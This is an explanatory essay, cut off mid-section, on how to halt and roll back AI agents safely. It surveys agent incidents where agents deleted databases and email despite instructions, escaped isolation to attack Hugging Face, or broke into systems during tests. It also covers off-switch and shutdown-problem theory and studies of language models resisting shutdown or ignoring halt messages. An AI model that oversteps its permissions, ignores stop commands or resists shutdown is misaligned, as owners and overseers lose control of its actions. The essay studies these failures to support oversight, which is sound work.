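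In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

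Senior staff noticed the unusual positions at the opening but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The router kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

This was a natural thing to try, since the trouble had started with the new code. But the orders still carried the flag and the seven servers still had Power Peg, so those servers began to do what the eighth was doing. Going back to an earlier version is safe only if that version can handle the current inputs. Like Cruise's pullover, the rollback was a standard response to a misdiagnosed problem.

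Disconnecting the router would not have required a diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Several other controls were missing or didn't work:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, although 212 orders going in and millions coming out would have been hard to miss.
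- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Knight's unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion.
- The main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also lagged when trading was heavy.
- Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

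When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short (sold shares it didn't own) about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Price movements could still cost it money, and it lost over $460 million on these positions. A switch that cut off the router after one minute would have prevented most of the trades, but someone would still have had to deal with the positions from that minute.

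The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, its first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. It also criticised Knight's response to earlier failures. In October 2011 a trading desk had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

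### Agents that went on deleting

An AI agent can cause similar problems with far less money at stake. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had told it not to change code without permission, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during what Fortune (2025) describes as a "code and action freeze". Lemkin's own post of 18 July, which The Stack reproduces, also places the deletion during a freeze.

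The freeze, whatever form it took, left the agent able to delete the database. Withdrawing its permission to write to the live data would have prevented the deletion. Lemkin also seems to have believed the agent when it said it couldn't undo the deletion, although Replit's documentation described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that also covers database changes. An agent's account of what can be recovered after an accident is weak evidence, so the owner should check the backups before giving up on the data.

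The next well-known case involved an expert, Summer Yue, who is Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026). On 23 February 2026 she posted that she had told OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her Mac mini, to confirm before acting, and had then watched it delete her email. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Yue wrote that the agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine, according to a screenshot described in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

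Yue suspected that her inbox was too large for the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the job triggered *compaction*, in which an agent running out of room for text replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The summary may have left out the instruction to ask first.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends restoring such rules from their original source after every compaction. The *harness* is the program around a model that sends it requests and carries out the actions it chooses. Having the harness block any deletion without a recorded approval would be safer still, since that check doesn't depend on what remains in the model's context.

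Several later reports describe even faster deletions. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* tells a similar story from September about Claude Code, but its source is a Reddit post that has since been deleted. The loss described in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* is also only alleged.

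If the nine-second figure is even roughly right, a stop button would not have helped, because nobody can receive an alert, understand it and find the button in that time. Protection against a deletion like this has to come from restricting the agent's permissions and keeping backups where it can't reach them.

### Stopping an agent from outside

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is much better documented. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and got onto the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), which summarises the official and independent investigations.

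Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems but couldn't end their processes. OpenAI, which controlled the processes, didn't yet know they were responsible. The emergency telephone line in California's robotaxi rules applies to cars whose owners are known, but with an unknown program, it may be impossible to tell from the network traffic whom to call.

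A month earlier, on 12 June, the US government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable. That would be plenty of time for an agent that depended on the model to finish moving a few thousand records, but not to finish a task that takes all day.

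Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. When someone could in principle have stopped an agentic system but didn't, they usually lacked the technical ability, whereas for informational and economic harms they usually lacked the legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact share is less reliable than the general pattern. Yue's case fits that pattern because she had the right to stop the agent but no working way to do it from her phone.

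### Why "cancelled" may not mean stopped

The simplest way to stop an agent is to ask it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tried this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini while they were checking the health of a server. The agents did not stop in any of the 40 runs. They acknowledged the halt message and carried on in all 20 runs where it appeared in the conversation, and never mentioned it when it appeared in a command's output.

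Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time in the same set-up, so the result depends heavily on the model, and all of these models are now old. When the harness ended the run as soon as it detected the halt message, all 120 trials across six models stopped, compared with 23% when the models were asked to stop in the same task. None of this involved a system with a reason to avoid being stopped, which would be a harder problem.

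Enforcement in the harness can also be incomplete. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none reliably prevented actions after the user had cancelled, rejected or timed out the run. In one common failure, the user cancels a run while a tool is working on a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. The user sees that the run has ended, but the tool finishes anyway. If the tool was issuing a refund, the customer still gets the money.

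Approvals can also fail when an agent requests two actions at once, such as closing an account and looking up an order. The framework may pause one for approval while carrying out the other. This is harmless if the other action is a lookup, but in Khan's tests, an action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models, before anyone could have rejected it. Khan chose tasks likely to trigger the problem, so this isn't the rate in everyday use. In more ordinary customer service tasks, the models mostly made one change at a time.

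Khan's remedy is a program outside the framework that every action must pass through. It holds each action until a person has decided whether to allow it, and rejects any that arrive after a cancellation. With it, none of the 1,200 runs leaked an action. However, it can't block a tool that somebody forgot to connect to it.

Joshi found a similar fault in a harness he had built. When a 30-second command was interrupted, the harness immediately returned "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end in all three trials. The harness then exited with the code for success. A wrong message like this can be worse than none, because the owner may start repairs while the command is still changing things.

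### What a safe stop needs in advance

Stopping properly therefore means ending every program the agent has started. Operating systems allow this if the harness puts the programs in one process group. The harness must also stop any helper agents and withdraw open requests for approval. Otherwise, in Joshi's example, someone could click "Allow" on a request still on the screen after the stop, and the action would go ahead. He also warns that a harness built to recover from crashes may treat a deliberate stop as a crash and resume the work on restart.

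To handle jobs that the agent has scheduled on other services, the harness needs a list of the jobs and where each will run, and permission to cancel them. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, includes such scenarios. An agent passes if it holds or cancels queued operations, saves its progress and waits for explicit permission to resume, and fails if it acknowledges the interruption but carries on.

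That saved progress is called a *checkpoint*, and the job can continue from it. Checkpoints can cause their own errors. In Khan's tests, the framework LangGraph restarted a paused step from its beginning, which repeated anything the step had done before the pause. If the step had already added £50 to a customer's balance, restarting it would add another £50. Engineers call an operation *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect, such as setting the balance to £50, and these operations make resuming much safer.

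A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. If a program crashes halfway through moving £100 between two accounts, the database discards the partial transfer. This works well within one database. Across several systems, a coordinator can have each one prepare its change and then signal them all to go ahead. But Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues explain in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) that long transactions slow everything down and can force one another to be undone.

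For longer jobs, engineers use a *saga*. They divide the work into small transactions and pair each with a compensating action, such as cancelling a flight booking. If the job fails, the system runs the compensating actions, normally in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

Some actions can't be adequately reversed by a later one. A second email can correct the first but can't unsend it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions beforehand by whether a system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. This seems sensible, since it is much easier to classify an action before the system takes it.

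An agent's memory should be easier to undo than its actions, but a proper rollback has to clear both the agent's text and the cache of calculations the model keeps to avoid reprocessing that text. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats undoing memory as always possible, because one can delete the later part of the text, whereas changes to the outside world may be permanent. However, *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) found that if a session keeps the cache, the agent can go on acting on a plan that no longer appears in its text.

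Expiring credentials can cut off an agent that nobody can reach. Suppose a password works for ten minutes and a separate service renews it only while the owner's permission stands. If the owner withdraws permission, an agent on an unreachable computer loses access within ten minutes, much as a German driverless car must stop when it loses its radio link. But ten minutes is far too long if the agent can empty a database in nine seconds, and credentials that expire in the middle of a step can leave it half done. Whoever cleans up also needs their own credentials.

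*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes reversing an agent's actions in its definition of interruptibility, and assigns responsibility for it to whoever controls the environment where the agent runs. This may be the business using the agent, the platform it runs on, or both. Shared responsibility could cause trouble during an overnight incident unless their contract settles who acts first.

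### Tests of undo for language-model agents

Few agents can currently undo much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that only correct their own stored information, and fewer works covered reversing a payment or a deletion.

Perera and colleagues built RAC, one of the more practical systems, which records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs the compensating actions in reverse order. Developers can specify these actions, for example that "cancel flight" undoes "book flight", or let a language model work out the pairs.

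The researchers compared RAC with an ordinary agent and with SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task and its compensating actions in advance. They had to repair SagaLLM's code to run it, so its results may not reflect the original fairly. On simulated telecom support tasks, the ordinary agent succeeded 45% of the time, RAC 99% and SagaLLM 100%. However, they also counted it as a success when a system handed the customer to a human without leaving unwanted changes, and SagaLLM completed only 2% of the tasks, compared with 99% for RAC.

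In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking was certain to fail, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. In three attempts each, the ordinary agent never succeeded, SagaLLM succeeded once, and RAC succeeded twice. With the stronger GPT-5.4 in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash, every system failed all three attempts.

Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but they show that a log and a capable model don't guarantee a clean undo. In most of these tests, a language model also had to work out which action cancels which, something an engineer can decide in advance and test.

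More worryingly, when RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it defaults to treating the tool as having no lasting effects. This is correct for a weather lookup but not for sending an email. The opposite default would produce more false alarms, but the owner would also learn that something might still need attention.

Other systems differ in when they decide how to recover. STRATUS, as *POLAR* (2026) describes it, keeps a stack of completed actions, and a separate agent reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. *POLAR* objects that people can check such a rollback only after it has happened. For a shop's customer database, it would be much better to know how to undo the agent's changes before it starts.

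### Halting after 6,000 of 10,000 records

Suppose the shop's agent has 10,000 customer records to move from an old database to a new one. It copies 20 records a second in batches of 800, and after each batch it checks the copies and deletes the originals. The owner halts it after it has copied 6,000 records, halfway through the eighth batch.

| Method | New database | Old database | Time needed | What must be ready |
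|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the process | 5,600 | 4,400 | Almost none | Each batch is one transaction; a log outside the agent; a way to end child processes |
| Finish the batch | 6,400 | 3,600 | 20 seconds | The harness checks for a stop after each batch; a time limit |
| Roll back after a kill | 0 | 10,000 | 280 seconds | Saved originals; a tested program for moving records back; a rule for later changes |

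Killing the process leaves 5,600 records in the new database because the database discards the unfinished transaction. Without transactions, the 400 copies from the current batch would remain, leaving those customers in both databases. Even with transactions, a kill could come after the new database has accepted a batch but before the agent has deleted the originals, leaving 800 duplicates. The shop could find them easily if every record has a unique number.

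Finishing the batch avoids this. It suits an owner who is happy with the agent's work but wants to stop because, for example, the shop is about to open. If the agent is putting the wrong addresses on records, though, finishing the batch will add 400 more. In case the agent never finishes, the harness kills it when the time limit is reached.

Rolling back takes longer than finishing the move, because 5,600 records have to go back and the agent had only 4,400 left to move. If 30 customers have changed their addresses in the new database since the move, restoring the saved originals would also erase those changes. The rollback program therefore has to keep the newer version of each record unless the agent made the change.

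Keeping all the originals until the agent has copied and checked all 10,000 customer records would be cheaper, since storing them twice for a day costs almost nothing. The owner could then go back by pointing the shop's website at the old database and copying over the 30 changed addresses.

The first two methods leave customer records split between two databases. This is a safe state if the website can check both, and the shop can stay in it for a week. If the website checks only the new one, thousands of customers can't log in, even though the agent has stopped and no records are missing.

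An owner who suspects the agent's work should probably kill the agent at once and decide later whether to have a separate program roll the work back. After the kill, the owner should check for scheduled jobs before doing anything slower, such as a rollback. Suppose the agent, expecting to finish in time, has scheduled the old database to be deleted at midnight. The shop would then lose the records of 4,400 customers if the agent had only been killed, and of all 10,000 if its work had also been rolled back.

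## The off-switch game: when a system has a reason to avoid being stopped

Rules for driverless cars assume that the car has no reason to avoid being stopped. A robotaxi may misread a collision or lose its connection, but its engineers don't have to consider whether a stop command interferes with a goal the car is pursuing. Engineers do have to consider this for an agent that pursues a goal and plans ahead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a well-known summary of the problem: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the shop's agent has to move 10,000 records and the owner halts it at 6,000, it fails. A capable enough agent could predict this and keep the owner from halting it, even if nobody had programmed it to protect itself.

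The theory describes agents by their preferences, but Thornley (2024) explains in *The shutdown problem* that an agent only has to act as if it had them. Shutdown here means that the agent stops operating altogether.

### Making an agent indifferent

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such a system lets them alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also makes sure its makers can still correct any agents it creates. The paper studies a shutdown button as the simplest case.

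Suppose an agent scores every outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected score. Its programmers have to decide what score to give shutting down after someone presses the button. If normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 3, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. A score of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the expected score of normal work changes.

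*Utility indifference* adjusts the agent's score so that it always expects the same score whether it is shut down or carries on. In a simple model, the agent then shuts down when told to and won't give up any of its score to change the chance that someone presses the shutdown button. But it also won't give up any of its score to keep the button working. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the button would take slightly more effort, it leaves that feature out.

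Soares and colleagues found another fault, which they illustrate with a coin toss. The agent scores 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If the button is pressed, the agent receives the score it would expect when the button stays unpressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent receives 10 whichever way the coin lands. An agent like this would arrange its own shutdown whenever its work went badly.

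*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down. If it escaped human control, it would then switch itself off instead of doing harm. It might also manipulate people into shutting it down. The paper acknowledges this danger but treats it as less serious than Soares and colleagues do. Such an agent would also be of little use to a shop with half its records moved, because it might stop before moving the rest.

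### The off-switch game with numbers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead give the agent the goal of doing what a human wants, but leave it uncertain about what that is. The agent can take an action it is considering at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or *defer*, proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the agent believes the action is worth +4 to the human with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. A human who always judges correctly would block every bad action, so deferring to that person is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. A human who errs a fifth of the time would block some good actions and allow some bad ones, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 5 = 1.52.

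The agent therefore gains by leaving its off switch alone, even with a fallible human in charge. The result changes if it is more confident:

| Option | Chance of +4 is 0.6 | Chance of +4 is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.4 | 3.55 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Defer to a human who errs a fifth of the time | 1.52 | 2.99 |

When the agent is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once yields 0.56 more on average than deferring to the fallible human. The human's correct vetoes would prevent an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.2, while the mistaken ones would forfeit an average gain of 0.95 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.76. With these payoffs, the agent has no incentive to defer once it is more than about 83% sure. An agent that is 95% sure would have an incentive to defer only if the human erred less than about 6% of the time.

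The general proofs follow the same pattern. Deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the agent is certain of what the human wants, deferring is best only when the human never errs. In the paper, a fallible human errs less often when more is at stake, which generally favours deferring more strongly than the fixed error rate used here does.

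"The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. German law requires a driverless vehicle to stop for any passenger who deactivates it, with no exception for a case like this.

### When deference breaks down

The agent decides whether to defer based on its own confidence, even if that confidence is misplaced. If the true chance of a good result is 0.6 but the agent believes it is 0.95, it acts at once and gets an average payoff of 0.4, when deferring to the fallible human would have averaged 1.52. The opposite mistake lowers the payoff less. An agent that believes the chance is 0.6 when it is really 0.95 defers and averages 2.99 instead of 3.55.

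Designers can't make an agent as uncertain as possible, though. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an agent that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of efficiency grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from, and a software agent usually has many.

The game also leaves out any loss from asking the human. In the first example, the agent would still defer to the fallible human if asking reduced its payoff by less than 1.12, but a long queue for an answer, like the one in San Francisco's blackout, could reduce it by more.

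Even a perfectly rational human may not be enough if the two sides know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, use the example of an assistant with a piece of code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

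| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The best policy for both of them is for the assistant to run the older code without asking and ask only about the newer code, which averages 1.75.

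The assistant can fix this by saying which code it has. The human can then make every decision correctly, and the average rises to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that allowing limited communication, or giving the human more information, can make an agent defer less. An approval request that leaves out the relevant fact may therefore be a poor safeguard.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer. It may not value learning what people want, or it may doubt that deferring would teach it their actual preferences. Soares and colleagues had already described a related problem, in which programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what produces that. The agent may investigate which drugs work best and resist anyone who tries to stop it from administering them. Its uncertainty about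 the means would not correct the mistake, which is in the instruction that tells it what to learn.

There is also a case for disobedience. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts a result by Milli and colleagues showing that an agent that understands a fallible human's wishes well can serve that person better by acting on those wishes than by following literal orders. But an agent that misunderstands the wishes might be just as confident that it has them right.

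### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley states the problem without assuming the agent is trying to serve anyone. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why this is hard.

The first assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, chooses fairly consistently and doesn't mind interfering with the button as such. Such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press.

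According to the second theorem, a useful agent will usually have such a preference. For example, an agent might be able to discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long one, it must prefer four in the long run to three in the short one. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one, so in at least 30 it has a reason to care when it is shut down.

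The third theorem is about patience. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now may give up the 50 to avoid being shut down before then. A more patient agent is usually more useful, but it will also give up more to control its shutdown button.

Thornley argues that if an agent were trained to dislike interfering with the button, nobody could be sure that the dislike covered methods the trainers hadn't thought of, or that it would outweigh an unusually attractive opportunity.

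### Replies to Thornley

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the theorems leave out the shutdown request. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, and still drop it when its owner tells it to. Likewise, an agent that learns people want it to stop has new evidence that carrying on may be harmful. If it cares about human preferences, it also has a reason not to ignore them.

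The numbers from the off-switch game show how far the first part of this reply goes. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that its action is good, and a human who errs a fifth of the time tells it to stop. The agent should lower its confidence to

0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.83

At that level, acting is still worth about 2.4, so the agent has a reason to ignore the request. But if a bad result were worth −50 instead of −5, acting would be worth 1.3 before the request and about −5.4 after it. Thorstad is concerned with catastrophes, where the evidence in a request should strongly affect the agent's decision. The reply is less reassuring about ordinary damage, and it requires the agent to agree with the human about how bad the result would be.

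Thornley has also explored giving the agent preferences only between runs of the same length, so that it has no reason to lengthen or shorten one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines similar gaps in an agent's preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. Cullen and colleagues have used Thornley's approach to train small agents to collect coins in a grid, where stepping on certain squares postpones the end of the game. The agents learned to choose at random between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either kind.

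Thorstad objects that this design wastes opportunities. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, such an agent still plays the short game half the time. Some of that loss is intentional, since the owner may not want coins that the agent got by delaying its own shutdown. But the loss is a drawback when a longer run is harmless, for example if an agent has to renew a server lease to finish its job.

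### Why some language models resist

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some language models interfered with shutdown in tests, depending on the model and the wording of its instructions.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a survival drive, which is that these models were trying to finish their task and their instructions didn't make clear whether finishing it or allowing shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, all three models they tested complied every time, even when told a newer model would replace them. The models also complied when the shutdown came after the task. A strong survival drive should have made them resist in both cases, though the researchers don't rule out a weak one.

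A commenter on the post argued that accepting this explanation means conceding the main point. If a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its task, it is doing what the theory predicts, and the theory never required a survival drive. Clearer instructions might fix shutdown avoidance without fixing other harmful actions that also help with a task. Another commenter replied that protecting one task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation.

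The task-completion reading fits the evidence better, but it is only somewhat reassuring for the person trying to stop the agent. It suggests a simple precaution, telling the agent that a stop takes priority over the task. But Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered even when explicitly told not to, so the instruction can't replace a stop enforced from outside the model.

### What safe interruptibility proves

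An agent can also learn to avoid stops through trial and error. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down outside and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore average about 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody intended to teach it that.

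A *safely interruptible* agent eventually learns to behave as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats this as one part of corrigibility. Whether an agent has the property depends on how it learns:

- Q-learning has it already. When this algorithm estimates the value of an action, it assumes that the best available action will follow, even if a person has forced a different one.
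- Sarsa, a similar algorithm, lacks it. It uses the action that actually followed, so forced stops distort its estimates. A small change corrects this, by substituting an action the agent would have chosen itself.
- A theoretical agent that can learn any predictable environment, given unlimited computing power, can also have the property.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to *policy search*, in which training adjusts an agent's behaviour directly. This gap is significant because developers commonly use such methods to train language models.

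The proofs also cover only long-run behavior, and they require some stop commands to fail during learning so that the agent can explore enough. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof for Q-learning, with its constant set to 1, the agent would still ignore about one stop command in 14 after a million steps. A smaller constant reduces the failures, but a regulator would still be unlikely to approve a robotaxi designed to ignore some stop commands.

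The result also doesn't guarantee that the agent stops in a good state. The designers decide what it does when interrupted, such as moving back from a cliff or freezing, and the theorem holds whatever they choose. A robot that drops a heavy box on someone's foot whenever a person interrupts it could still be safely interruptible. Pony.ai's car ran into a street sign after its software shut down the ADS, even though the car had no incentive to resist the shutdown.

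Learning to ignore future interruptions can even leave an agent in a worse state when it is stopped. If the shop's owner halts the agent every evening at six, an agent that plans as if it will never be halted again has no reason to avoid starting a new batch at one minute to six. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that an agent should prepare its current tasks for a scheduled stop, and say this may need "a completely different solution".

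Soares and colleagues assume for most of their paper that programmers can specify what shutting down means, but they admit that this is hard in itself. If an agent is partway through constructing a building, halting all its machinery at once could endanger people nearby. Taking down what it has built could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

*Human Control* (2023) comes closer to specifying an end state. Its model separates an agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and any subagents have shut down. Under its definition, the problem is solved only if the expected outcome is at least zero on a scale of how good outcomes are for the human. For the building site, somebody would still have to work out whether meeting that condition means stopping the crane immediately or letting it lower its load first.

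## Which vehicle rules carry over to software agents

A crane that must lower its load before stopping needs a rule about what state it should end up in, and regulators have already written such rules for driverless cars. But most people who apply vehicle regulation to software agents have started with a different part of it, SAE's levels of automation.

### Levels of autonomy for agents

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, adapts SAE's levels into a scale for AI agents. At level 1 a system can carry out a single automated task, and at level 5 it can perform all tasks without oversight, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

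*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels modeled on J3016. At level 1, a person approves each action. At level 3, the agent decides within set boundaries, for example approving expenses up to $1,000 and asking about larger ones.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision, so a capable agent that has to ask before each step is still at a low level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses their levels to sort companies' own agents by risk, and cites J3016 as proof that such a scale can anchor regulation. *Levels of Autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes a scale to help decide who is liable for harm an agent causes, with the UK's Automated Vehicles Act as its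 case study.

SAE's levels have serious critics. *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Stayton and Stilgoe, Technology and Society, 2020) calls them misleading and argues that they now benefit developers far more than the public. It also criticizes them for implying that progress means more autonomy. *Unsafe At Any Level*, in Communications of the ACM, says the levels describe what the machine can do but ignore how a person is supposed to work with it. The person gets whatever the engineers couldn't automate, such as watching for rare failures, which people can't do well for long. Koopman's *Op-Ed* (Streetsblog USA, 2021) gives up on using the levels to educate the public and proposes categories based on who is responsible for what.

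Scales for agents have similar problems. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) compares several scales whose top levels have little in common. Level 5 on SAE's scale means a car can drive in any environment, while on another scale it means a system can do tasks lasting a week or a month. Reavis also asks whether an agent that needs approval for some actions but not others should have one level or several.

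Feng and colleagues avoid part of the criticism, because nothing in their scale makes a higher level better. But a level doesn't describe how an agent should stop. Reavis requires a kill switch at level 4 without specifying what state the system should be in afterwards. The most useful distinction among J3016's levels is between levels 3 and 4, which differ in who has to get the car to a minimal risk condition. An agent's documentation could name the end state and who has to bring it about, without a numbered level.

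### The rules on stopping

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser to NHTSA, drew five lessons for other kinds of AI in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Driverless cars stop when they can't resolve their uncertainty, which she calls an important safety feature, but she notes that the stopped cars proved unexpectedly hard to manage. She wants regulators to set operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits accordingly, instead of deferring to the industry.

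| Vehicle rule | Counterpart for a software agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Authorised scope: the tasks, data, accounts and amounts the agent may handle | Well, if something other than the agent enforces it |
| Minimal risk condition | An end state declared for each task before it starts | Well, but there is no common default |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | A wind-down procedure with a time limit | Well, if somebody has tested it |
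| Remote assistance | Human approval of particular actions | Well, including its staffing problems |
| Emergency geofencing | An outside authority's order to leave a system | Only if the authority can find out who runs the agent |
| Immobilization reports | Reports of stops that left work in a bad state | Well, but they need reliable logs |

### Authorised scope

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes an operational design domain for AI systems in general, which would include the intended application and users. For the shop's agent, the scope might be moving customer records and paying refunds of up to £50 during opening hours.

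Such limits can be easier to enforce in software than on a road. A shop can keep its agent out of the payroll system by withholding the password, but no similar barrier can keep a car out of fog. Reavis insists on this kind of technical enforcement because a policy that restricts an agent to test systems does little if the agent can also log in to the live ones.

SAE relies on the automated driving system to determine when it has left its domain. Copying this rule for agents would be a mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret the evidence of this. One eventually recognised its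 mistake and stopped, but Anthropic's reruns suggest this may have been luck.

A check on a software agent's scope has to work even when the agent is wrong about where it is operating. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* similarly argues that robots need safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right.

Passwords can't enforce every limit, however. If the shop authorises its agent to settle "routine" complaints, somebody or something has to judge which complaints are routine. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues also point out in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (OpenAI, 2023) that an agent can get round a restriction by persuading someone by email to take the forbidden action.

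### An end state for each task

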